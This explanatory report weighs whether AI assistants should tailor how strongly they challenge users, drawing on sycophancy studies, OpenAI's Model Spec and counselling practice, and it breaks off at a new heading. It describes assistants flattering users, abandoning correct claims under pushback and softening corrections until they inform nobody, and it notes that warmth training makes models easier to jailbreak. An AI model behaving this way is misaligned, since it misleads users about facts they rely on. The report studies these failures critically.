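# Adjusting How Much an AI Assistant Challenges Each User

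## What it means for an assistant to challenge a user, and what can be adjusted

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and does tasks in ordinary language. People ask it about business plans, essays, symptoms and family quarrels, and they are sometimes mistaken. A challenge is anything the assistant says that tells a user a belief, plan or piece of work may be wrong. This report also calls it "pushback" or "disagreement". An assistant can vary how readily and how bluntly it challenges users. It can also adjust this for each person based on what it has picked up about them, such as that they are grieving, very young or a professional in the field.

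People disagree about whether an AI assistant should adjust how much it challenges each user, partly because the wording is loose. "Going easier on someone" may mean choosing kinder words, leaving small faults unmentioned, or telling the person something false.

A plan for a café forecasts monthly sales of 4,000, costs of 2,500 and a profit of 1,500. But the costs leave out the monthly rent of 2,000, so the café would actually lose 500 a month. Four people submit this plan to an assistant and ask for its opinion: an accountant, a first-time founder who has never drawn up a budget, a person whose partner has recently died, and a person who is elated after two nights without sleep. The sums are the same for all four, but almost everything else about the reply could differ.

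### The features of a challenge

The verdict is what the assistant thinks is true or advisable. Delivery is the wording, order, tone and directness with which it gives that verdict. Two other settings are separate from both. The threshold for objecting is how serious a problem must be before the assistant raises it without being asked, and persistence is how firmly the assistant keeps to its point when the user disagrees.

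| Feature | The café plan at one setting | The café plan at another |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The café loses 500 a month | The café makes 1,500 a month |
| Threshold for objecting | Mentions the rent and a spelling slip on the menu | Mentions only the rent |
| Order of praise and criticism | "The rent is missing. The menu is good." | "The menu is good. The rent is missing." |
| Directness | "This plan loses money." | "Is the rent in here somewhere?" |
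| Warmth | "Rent omitted." | "You've put real care into this, and I'm sorry to bring up a problem." |
| Amount of explanation | "With rent: −500." | Works through 4,000 − 2,500 − 2,000 and explains why rent falls due even in a bad month |
| Persistence | Repeats the point if the user says the rent doesn't matter | Drops it |

The missing rent equals half the forecast sales, so it is serious enough to raise with all four people under any sensible threshold. An assistant might reasonably mention the spelling slip to the founder but not to the bereaved person. Directness is harder to classify, because "Is the rent in here somewhere?" contains no false statement, yet a founder could answer "no" and still not realise that the café loses money.

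In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) sort replies into seven types on a scale from challenge to agreement: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Omission is on the agreeing side of neutral, so a reply that discusses the menu at length but leaves out the rent counts as a step towards endorsing the plan. That seems right, since the user will probably take it that way. They also record whether agreement was warranted. If the accountant says that 4,000 less 2,500 is 1,500, the assistant should agree, and a strong challenge would also be a mistake.

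Designers can set how much an assistant challenges users separately from its tone, at least in the instructions they write. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave three assistants the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, but told one to agree with users, another to stay impartial and the third to question users' views.

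In practice, models can also be polite to a user without giving up their claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, wrote 2,310 scenarios in which a user objects to an answer, and collected replies from 14 models. The models validated the user in 85% of replies but kept their original claim in 65%. They apologised in a third of replies, and kept the claim in 59% of those. The 65% figure is rough, because two human coders who labelled a sample of the replies agreed on what had happened to the claim only 69% of the time. But the models differed by more than this disagreement can explain. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

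### What an assistant can know about the person

Personalisation means changing replies according to information about the individual user. The user may state this information, as when an accountant writes "I'm an accountant", or the assistant may guess it, as when the accountant only uses the word "accruals". An inferred state is a guess like this, drawn from the conversation or from stored history. How often such guesses are right is an empirical question.

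Some facts about a person, such as their profession, last for years, while others, such as elation after two sleepless nights, may pass within days. The difference matters most when an assistant keeps a memory between conversations. If it misreads someone as being in crisis but doesn't store that guess, the error ends with the chat. If it stores the guess, it may still be treating that person cautiously months later, when they want a quick check of a spreadsheet. Putting a user in the wrong category is misclassification, whether or not anyone notices.

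Expertise and vulnerability should also be treated separately. Expertise affects how much explanation a person needs. Vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition that makes a given reply more likely to harm that person than others. A user can be both expert and vulnerable. For example, a reply that suits an accountant's knowledge may be wrong for them if they have just lost their partner.

### How much assistants challenge people now

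Before any adjustment, most assistants challenge users very little. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known comparison with human advisers. It is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of social sycophancy, its term for excessively protecting a user's self-image.

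The study used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, on topics such as relationships, that ordinary people had already answered. It put the same requests to 11 models between March and September 2025. GPT-4o, one of the 11, then checked every reply for each behaviour. Three human annotators reviewed a sample of 450 and mostly agreed with it. The models emotionally validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans. They avoided clear guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60%. In the café case, validation would be saying "it's natural to feel excited about this". Leaving the framing unchallenged would mean answering a question about how to spend the 1,500 profit.

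The human figures shouldn't be treated as the correct level. They come from crowdsourced replies, many of which also left the user's framing unchallenged, and a grieving user may deserve more validation than strangers online usually offer. Another part of the benchmark avoids this problem by presenting both sides of the same quarrel, each as though its author were the user, and asking for a ruling. In 48% of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong, which no view about the right amount of warmth can justify.

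Those models are now old, and the newer measurements use different tests. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) applied parts of ELEPHANT to four later systems. They used quarrels in which online readers had blamed the poster, along with the two-sided quarrels, and compared the consumer apps with the API, the programming connection that developers and most researchers use. Averaged over four kinds of social sycophancy, the rate in the apps was 82% for ChatGPT-5.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, each at least ten points higher than through the API. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the reverse, with 61% in the app and 68% through the API. These percentages have no human comparison and can't be compared with the 72% and 88%. They do suggest that tests run through the API, as most are, understate the sycophancy that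 the public encounters.

Sycophancy rankings don't carry over well from one test or model version to the next. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten recent models and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most, whereas an earlier Gemini model was the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 specialists for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about whether softened feedback or a comforting tone counts.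 The same team reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found only one that dealt with assistants lowering their standards, or adapting their feedback, to suit a user's assumed level of competence, which is the adjustment that matters most for the founder.

### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, then on example conversations. People then compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those replies higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people in existing preference data were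 more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a lean becomes a habit (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this training). In the idealised case, the new probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ is the old probability reweighted by its score $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

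Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors higher-scoring replies. Suppose that a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its replies, that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one, and that $\beta = 1$. The agreeing replies then have a weight of 0.3 × 2.72, or about 0.82, against 0.7 for the correcting ones, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%. If the correcting replies score higher, agreement falls. Shapira and his co-authors found that, when a user had suggested a wrong answer, publicly available reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

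OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model endorsed users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, although OpenAI's published rules discourage sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

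But approval training probably isn't the whole cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was already there before the preference stage, which raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. That fits the formula, which allows movement in either direction. Human approval may still have had an influence earlier, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote a good part of the example conversations. The preference data also seem to favor agreement less than is usually assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, in three large collections, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the gap was often widest where the user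 was right.

For the café plan, the important failure is accepting the user's framing by assuming that the listed costs are all the costs. In the ELEPHANT work, Cheng and colleagues found that preference data reward validation and indirectness but show no significant difference on framing. Yang and colleagues found that models accepted users' framing even before any training on conversations. Making an assistant less eager to please might therefore do little to help it notice that the rent is missing.

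Information about the user also affects how much a model challenges them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed more often when the user seemed closed to disagreement (34% of cases) than when the user seemed open to it (14%). The personas were artificial and the messages were written to elicit agreement, so these are not everyday rates. But assistants evidently already adapt how much they challenge each user, without anyone having decided that they should.

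### Four positions

One option is to challenge everyone equally. The accountant, the founder, the bereaved person and the sleepless one would all read the same words about the rent. Nobody could then miss a warning because the assistant guessed wrong about them, and outsiders could check the policy by sending in the same plan twice. But the reply would fit nobody especially well, because the accountant would have to read an explanation of rent and the bereaved person would get a tone meant for the average customer. The policy also doesn't settle how much the assistant should challenge everyone, and the present level is hardly neutral.

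On a more permissive view, the assistant gives every user the same verdict but can vary how it delivers it. All four people learn that the café loses 500 a month. The assistant tells the accountant in one line, writes out the subtraction for the founder, and acknowledges that the bereaved person is having a hard time. This requires a common minimum that the assistant tells every user, whatever it has inferred about them. Here the minimum would be the missing rent and the resulting loss. The view works only if people come away with the same information from different wordings.

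Full adaptation also lets the threshold, the timing and the advice depend on the person. With the bereaved user, the assistant might wait to discuss the rent if nothing has to be signed soon. With the elated user, it might press harder and suggest sleeping before committing any money. A good friend does this too, and some of it is hard to object to, since the right advice depends on who is asking, even when the accounts are the same. But the more the response depends on a guess about the user, the more harm a wrong guess can do. Getting models to adjust selectively is also difficult in practice. In the ELEPHANT study, two models told to be less validating, indirect or accepting "when it is appropriate to do so" tended to apply the instruction to every request or to none.

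The remaining position allows adaptation only at the user's request. Someone who wants bluntness asks for it, and the assistant doesn't act on guesses about anyone's state of mind. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account of the April 2025 failure, leans this way in promising users "greater control over how ChatGPT behaves", though it does not rule out other kinds of adaptation. This approach has the advantage that users consent to what they get, but people don't always ask for what would serve them. The founder may not know that a plan can be checked more strictly. The person who has been awake for two nights may ask only for encouragement, and someone still has to decide whether the assistant should raise concerns about the rent anyway.

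## Can the wording change while the facts stay the same?

The most common compromise is to give everyone the same verdict and change only the wording. This seems to have no downside, since nobody gets a false or needlessly harsh answer.

Changing the wording for each user while keeping the facts the same works only if the assistant can change its tone without changing its answer, and if readers come away with the same belief whichever wording they get. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither holds automatically.

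### OpenAI's rule against sycophancy

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI first released it in May 2024 (*SpecEval*, 2025) and has revised it several times since. TechYes reported that, under the February 2025 edition, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question. It should also correct a false statement politely instead of playing along. OpenAI's Joanne Jang said users shouldn't have to "carefully engineer their prompt to not get the model to just agree".

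If the rent is a problem, an assistant should say so both to a person who writes "Is this café plan sound?" and to one who writes "I've put my heart into this café plan." The rule is about phrasing, but it extends to differences between users, because an assistant guesses much about someone from how they phrase things.

OpenAI also limits personalisation directly. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Guidelines, the lowest level, are defaults that can give way to contextual cues or a user's history. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to suspend the guideline against swearing. Defaults one level higher give way only to an explicit instruction. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalisation must never override anything above a guideline, so an inference about the user's state can change only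 the lowest-level defaults.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that the company reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

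Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and considers them "philosophically and practically similar". The principles that include the limit on personalisation have not changed. Mowshowitz summarises the new section on context as telling the model to adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. An assistant that leaves out the rent because it guesses that the bereaved person would rather not know makes both mistakes.

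None of this settles how far a reply can soften a fact and still convey it. A reply could mention the rent in its thirtieth line, as something the owner may wish to look into, and arguably still give "the same factual answer" as a reply that opens with the loss. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of OpenAI tests for how well its models follow the Spec, but testing a model's replies can't show what a person understood from them.

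### What readers take from a soft correction

*Pushback in a Haystack*, an October 2026 study by researchers at the University of Washington and five other institutions, looked at both the replies and the readers. The researchers turned wrong answers from multiple-choice exams into 2,685 false statements across five languages. They then wrote to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a student who wanted search terms or a professor who wanted academic papers, and mentioned a false statement in the request. As with the founder who asks how to invest the 1,500 profit, the user hasn't asked the assistant to check the claim, but it should still speak up.

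The models objected in 65.3% of these replies. Most models objected more often when the researchers asked outright whether the statement was true, so these models had left out some corrections they could have made.

Many of the objections were also hard to spot. The researchers labelled phrases in each reply, separating explicit refutations ("is false") from indirect objections ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"). Typically, fewer than half of the objecting replies contained an explicit refutation. The models mixed objection with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all replies, and most tended to put the praise or confirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its replies.

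To test how people responded to such replies, the researchers recruited 300 paid online participants who spoke English, German or Chinese, and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of reply. Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale, read a model's reply to each one, and rated the statements again. The researchers presented the task as a test of search suggestions and had participants list three search terms from each reply to make sure they read it.

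| Kind of reply | How it might sound for the café | English and German speakers | Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction, no affirmation | "That profit is wrong. The rent is missing." | Beliefs moved towards the truth | No reliable change |
| Indirect objection, no affirmation | "The profit may depend on how you treat rent." | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Affirmation, then indirect objection | "A careful plan. The profit may depend on how you treat rent." | No reliable change | Beliefs moved towards the truth |
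| Affirmation only | "A careful plan with a healthy profit." | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Even the explicit corrections often failed. After reading them, English speakers rated the false statements "inaccurate" only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect objections, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. This is probably because the topics were technical and the replies were very long, averaging 46.7 lines with the objection in two or three of them.

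The Chinese result is hard to explain. Readers who are used to indirect speech might well pick up a hint that others miss, but that wouldn't explain why an explicit correction failed to move them. The Chinese speakers were also better educated than the others. With 300 people spread over three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only about 25 members, so the result may be noise. This evidence is too weak to conclude that assistants should hint to Chinese speakers and be blunt with German speakers.

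There are other reasons for caution. The participants hadn't come up with the false statements themselves and had nothing at stake, whereas the founder wrote the café plan and may lose money on it. That could make the founder read more carefully, or resist the correction more. The replies were also real model output rather than one text with a few words swapped, so the explicit and indirect ones may have differed in other ways too.

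The most important gap is that the study didn't test replies that combine an explicit correction with some affirmation. The researchers wanted a fifth group to read such replies, but the models wrote too few of them. The compromise calls for exactly this kind of reply, such as "I can see how much work went into this. The profit is wrong, because the rent is missing." The study is therefore good evidence that vague corrections fail to inform many readers, but it provides very little evidence on whether explicit corrections with affirmation also fail.

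The researchers also tried a simple fix, making the models begin each reply with "Wait a minute." This increased objections to false statements and reduced the softening. In English, some models objected as often as they did when asked directly to check a claim. But some of the added objections were to true statements, so an assistant that objects more readily will sometimes tell the accountant that a correct figure is wrong.

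### Three replies about the rent

Here are three ways of telling the founder about the problem:

1. "The rent is missing. With it, the café loses 500 a month."
2. "You've clearly worked hard on this, so I'm sorry to bring bad news. The rent is missing, and with it the café loses 500 a month."
3. "This is a thoughtful plan with a great menu. You might like to revisit fixed costs such as rent, to make the forecast even stronger."

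The second reply is kinder than the first but contains the same two facts: the plan leaves out the rent, and the café loses money as a result. The third reply mentions rent but contains neither fact. A generous marker might count it as pushback, but the founder could agree with all of it, make a note to look at the rent in the spring, and still expect 1,500 a month.

That suggests a softened objection has stopped informing the reader if they can accept every sentence in it and still keep the mistaken belief. By this test, the apology in the second reply does no harm, because the facts are still there. The third reply fails because it uses "revisit" instead of "missing" and "even stronger" instead of stating the loss.

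An assistant usually softens criticism by degrees, and it tends to drop the consequence before the fault. If it changes "the café loses 500 a month" to "that affects the result", the reader has to do the subtraction. An accountant will do it without thinking, but a founder who has never drawn up a budget may assume that the effect is small. If the assistant then changes "the rent is missing" to "have you thought about rent?", the founder can truthfully answer yes without realizing that the budget leaves it out. Because the same words can inform one reader and not another, one soft version may not work for everyone. A person who knows less about budgets may need a more explicit reply, however gently the assistant puts it.

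A reply can also fail because it is too long. If the second version appears two-thirds of the way through a page about suppliers, opening hours and wall colours, the founder may never reach it. One kind sentence before the bad news does little harm, but forty lines of other advice are much more likely to hide it.

There is a further problem with hedges, which is that they become worthless if the assistant uses them all the time. A reader learns from a sentence only to the extent that it is likelier to appear when something is wrong than when nothing is. In odds form:

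$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{words})}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{fault})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{no fault})}$$

Suppose the founder starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a serious fault, or odds of 1 to 4. If the assistant suggests revisiting fixed costs in 90% of its replies to faulty plans and 60% of its replies to sound ones, the suggestion multiplies those odds by 1.5 and should raise the founder's estimate to about 27%. If the assistant writes "the café loses money" for 90% of faulty plans but 2% of sound ones, that statement should raise the estimate to about 92%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more often the assistant uses the same wording for sound plans, the weaker that wording is as evidence of a fault. A founder who has used the assistant before may therefore be right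 to give little weight to its suggestion about fixed costs.

Current models may well add caveats and small disagreements that have little to do with whether a claim is true. *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (Horn, 2026), a short forum post from November, makes this complaint about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it is one user's impression, with no measurements. If that impression is right, adding more mild objections to fight sycophancy could make each one less informative.

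### What happens when developers train a model to be warm

Even if the second reply works on the founder, the assistant still has to produce it. Developers who want kinder replies often train the assistant to give them, and that training can change more than they intended.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. The study was published in Nature in April 2026, after a first version in July 2025. They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained all five models on the rewritten conversations, which in principle taught them only a new style.

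Ibrahim and colleagues then compared each warm model with its original on questions that have right answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase (8.6 points) on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than this average for plain questions.

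Adding a sentence in which the user expressed sadness widened the gap in error rates between the warm and original models to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. The warm models were also worse at correcting people. When a user attached a wrong belief to the question ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

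The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), which has the same title, gives an example of this. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax. A warmer model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". This friendly opening is dangerous for a user who needs an ambulance.

The obvious worry is that training a model on anything might damage it, so the researchers ran several controls:

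- They gave the models standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The models still knew roughly as much as before.
- They checked whether shorter replies explained the errors, since warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. After they adjusted for length, the average gap fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
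- They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, and they made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition.

The cold control is the most convincing of these. It used the same conversations and the same kind of training, so neither can have caused the damage. But the cold style was more direct as well as less friendly, and the warm style included validating language along with empathy and informality. The study therefore doesn't show whether the harm came from friendliness or from learning to validate and avoid directness. This distinction matters a great deal for the compromise, because a sentence like "I'm sorry, this must be a hard month" is friendly without validating anything in the forecast.

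Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so in human writing warmth may go together with avoiding contradiction, and a model that learns one may pick up the other. Alternatively, human raters may have rewarded warm replies over correct ones in earlier training. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect, and they note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs. All five models are also old now.

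Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked at whether such costs are built into warmth or come from the training examples. They found that ordinary warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their safety rules. When they rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down, jailbreaking became less successful in tests on four models. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, but both results can hold because a model that refuses a plain request may still be jailbroken. Cheung and Yang tested safety, not factual accuracy, so their experiments don't show that the same method would fix the factual errors. The results do suggest that a model can learn to be warm from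 examples in which the assistant is warm without giving in.

### When knowing the user makes a model more critical

The warmth study changed the models themselves, but an assistant that adjusts to each user usually leaves the model unchanged and adds information about the person to the conversation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) studied how this affects nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

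The researchers generated 500 user profiles from random combinations of age, education, personality and similar traits. Each model answered the same question with and without a profile, and was not told how to use it. GPT-4o Mini then compared the two replies on several measures. A score of 50% means the profile made no difference.

On requests for personal advice, replies written with a user profile were more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. With a profile, the models' replies were usually gentler and also questioned the user's view of the problem more, which is close to what the compromise is meant to achieve.

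This effect didn't appear in every setting. On quarrels in which most online readers had blamed the poster, profiles again made the replies more validating and more hedged, but had no consistent effect on how the models assigned blame. In debates, where the model had taken a position and the user agreed or disagreed with it, a profile made the model more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl explain that a profile strengthens whatever behavior seems to fit the model's role, so a model acting as an adviser uses the information to diagnose, while one acting as a peer uses it to get along with the user.

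They also had two copies of one model, Qwen3 235B, argue for ten rounds, with one defending a position and the other objecting to it. Giving the defender its opponent's profile had no significant effect on its own. But when the opponent drew on made-up personal experience in every objection, the defender abandoned its position significantly more often than when the objections were generic. In the café example, the founder might reply, "I ran a market stall for six years and the rent always took care of itself". The assistant could give a clear first answer about the rent and still abandon it later in the conversation.

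Several differences could explain why these results seem to contradict the warmth study. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models on thousands of warm replies, which changes how a model answers everyone. A profile gives the model facts about one person without specifying how to use them. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested an approach between the two, instructing three of the original models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, although one model lost as much as 14 points when users stated a wrong belief. So an instruction is probably safer than training, but it can still reduce accuracy.

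The two studies also measured different things. The warmth study counted wrong answers to factual questions. Kelley and Riedl's advice test had no right answers, and recorded only which of two replies accepted the user's framing more. On factual questions, they found that a profile didn't systematically increase sycophancy. Their profiles were lists of traits, while the warmth study's worst results came when users said they were sad. Neither study tested a grieving person's business plan, which would need both a factual check and some tact.

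The more independent replies also may not have been better. Kelley and Riedl describe the models as reframing problems in terms of the user's traits, which were random. Told that the founder is anxious, an assistant might reply that the real issue is fear of failure. That rejects the founder's framing but doesn't address the rent. In the Meta study covered earlier, a short profile raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 points on average, which fits the debate results better than the advice results. The evidence suggests that adding a profile can make a model more critical in some settings, but a designer can't count on it.

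Kelley and Riedl caution that people may take a warm, heavily hedged reply as agreement, even when a careful reading shows that it isn't.

The compromise can probably work if the assistant's designers make sure that rewording a reply doesn't change its verdict. In the warmth study, GPT-4o's warm rewrites were supposed to keep the original meaning, and the researchers compared 50 of them with the originals before using the data, so the rewriting presumably kept most of the facts. The trouble appeared when models trained on the rewrites had to answer new questions in that style. An assistant could therefore work out that the café loses 500 a month before it considers anything about the user, reword the reply to suit the person, and then check that the new version still states both the missing rent and the loss. This wouldn't help much with a user who keeps arguing, because the pressure comes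 after the first reply. To handle that, a model probably needs to have learned how to disagree kindly but firmly, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies from skilled therapists.

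## How counsellors adjust challenge to the client, and whether it works

Training an assistant on skilled therapists' replies would help only if therapists know how to disagree with people without driving them away. Counsellors have argued for decades about how to do this and have run trials to settle it. Many now favour calibrated challenge, fitting the strength and form of a challenge to what the client can use at that moment.

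There is fairly good evidence that a respectful, exploratory manner works at least as well as a harsh one. There is much less evidence that counsellors get better results by matching their manner to the type of client, as an assistant would if it adjusted to its guesses about users.

### Why addiction counsellors turned against confrontation

Much of the research comes from the treatment of alcohol and drug problems, where American counsellors once challenged clients as hard as they could. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces this to a belief that people with addictions were in deep denial, which only an attack could overcome. Synanon, a community of recovering addicts that began in California in 1958, held group sessions of ridicule and verbal abuse. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American programmes were modelled on it. In a case the Wall Street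 Journal described in 1983, colleagues surrounded a company executive and threatened to sack him unless he got help. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director told him to "shut up and listen".

Counsellors using this approach had no way to tell when they were wrong, because they took a client's admission as confirmation of the problem and any disagreement as denial. White and Miller point out that people usually become defensive when accused, so counsellors were probably causing much of the denial they saw. They cite a 1985 study showing that counsellors could raise and lower the same client's resistance within a single session by switching between directing and listening.

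An assistant could make the same error. If it curtly tells the founder that the café plan loses money and the founder snaps back, it may conclude that this user can't take disagreement, even though the founder would have reacted differently to another wording.

### A session of motivational interviewing

William Miller, the psychologist who co-wrote that history, introduced a gentler alternative called motivational interviewing in 1983. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide, presents it as a counselling style for people who both want to change and don't want to.

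*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) describes four processes: engaging the client, focusing on a topic, evoking the client's own reasons to change, and planning. Suppose Dan drinks a bottle of wine most evenings, and his wife has sent him to a counsellor.

Suppose a client named Dan begins, "I'm only here because my wife thinks I'm an alcoholic. I work hard and I've earned a drink." An old-school counsellor would call this denial. A motivational interviewer might say, "You have long days, and the wine is how you switch off." This is a reflection, a short statement of what the client seems to mean. *Motivational Interviewing* (Resnicow and McMaster, 2012) describes reflection as a way of testing a hypothesis, and a wrong guess can still be useful because the client corrects it. Dan might answer, "It's not that. I can't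 sleep without it." The counsellor has now learned about Dan's trouble sleeping without making him defend himself, and they agree to talk about it.

Next the counsellor tries to get Dan to describe how his behaviour conflicts with his goals. Some practitioners hand the client a list of values and ask which matter most. Dan picks "good parent", and the counsellor asks how the wine fits with that. Dan says, "I was too groggy to take my daughter swimming on Saturday." He has now given his own reason against the wine, and counsellors who use this method assume that people are more likely to act on opinions they have voiced. Practitioners call such statements "change talk", and call arguments for staying the same "sustain talk".

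Another way to get change talk is to ask Dan how important it is to him to cut down, on a scale from zero to ten. If he says five, the counsellor asks, "Why not a three?" Dan then has to give reasons for changing, whereas "Why only five?" would have him defending his drinking. If he wavers, the counsellor might state both sides: "You'd miss the wine in the evening, and you'd like your Saturdays back."

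The counsellor also asks before giving facts: "What do you know about alcohol and sleep? Would it help if I told you a bit more?" If Dan agrees, the counsellor says that alcohol helps people fall asleep but tends to wake them later in the night, then asks, "What do you make of that?" Resnicow and McMaster call this sequence elicit, provide, elicit. Unasked-for advice can provoke reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed, and asking first is meant to avoid it.

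If Dan still answers everything with "yes, but", the counsellor can try an amplified reflection, which overstates his position: "So there's nothing about the drinking that bothers you." Ideally Dan replies, "Well, I wouldn't say nothing." But he could also say "Exactly". Resnicow and McMaster warn that the technique sometimes backfires and that the counsellor must avoid any hint of sarcasm. Once Dan sounds committed to some change, he and the counsellor plan what he will try.

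The counsellor in this example adjusts to what Dan has just said, without needing to decide what type of person he is. However, Resnicow and McMaster note that the method seems to work best with people who resist change and may be counterproductive with those who arrive highly motivated. Those clients would do better to go straight to planning.

Some of this would work well on the café plan. Counsellors sometimes reflect back what a client has left out, and "You haven't mentioned the rent" is a good way to raise the problem. But the founder doesn't know that the café loses money, whereas Dan knows how much he drinks and has difficulty deciding what to do about it.

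Motivational interviewing was developed for problems like Dan's. Its practitioners generally don't try to correct false beliefs directly, and Resnicow and McMaster describe a counsellor who rolls with resistance as "essentially agreeing with the client, even if the statement is factually incorrect". An assistant that did this with the forecast profit of 1,500 would be sycophantic. An amplified reflection such as "So this plan has no weak points at all" would be worse. It might prompt second thoughts in person, but on a screen the founder could easily take it as the assistant's verdict, and a user with a delusion could misread a similar reflection of their belief.

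Asking permission is safer, because the founder learns that a problem exists from the question itself: "There's a problem with the costs. Shall I go through it?" If the founder says no, an assistant that keeps to a common minimum still has to mention the missing rent and the loss, so the answer could only change how much the assistant explains.

### Questions that lead to a fact

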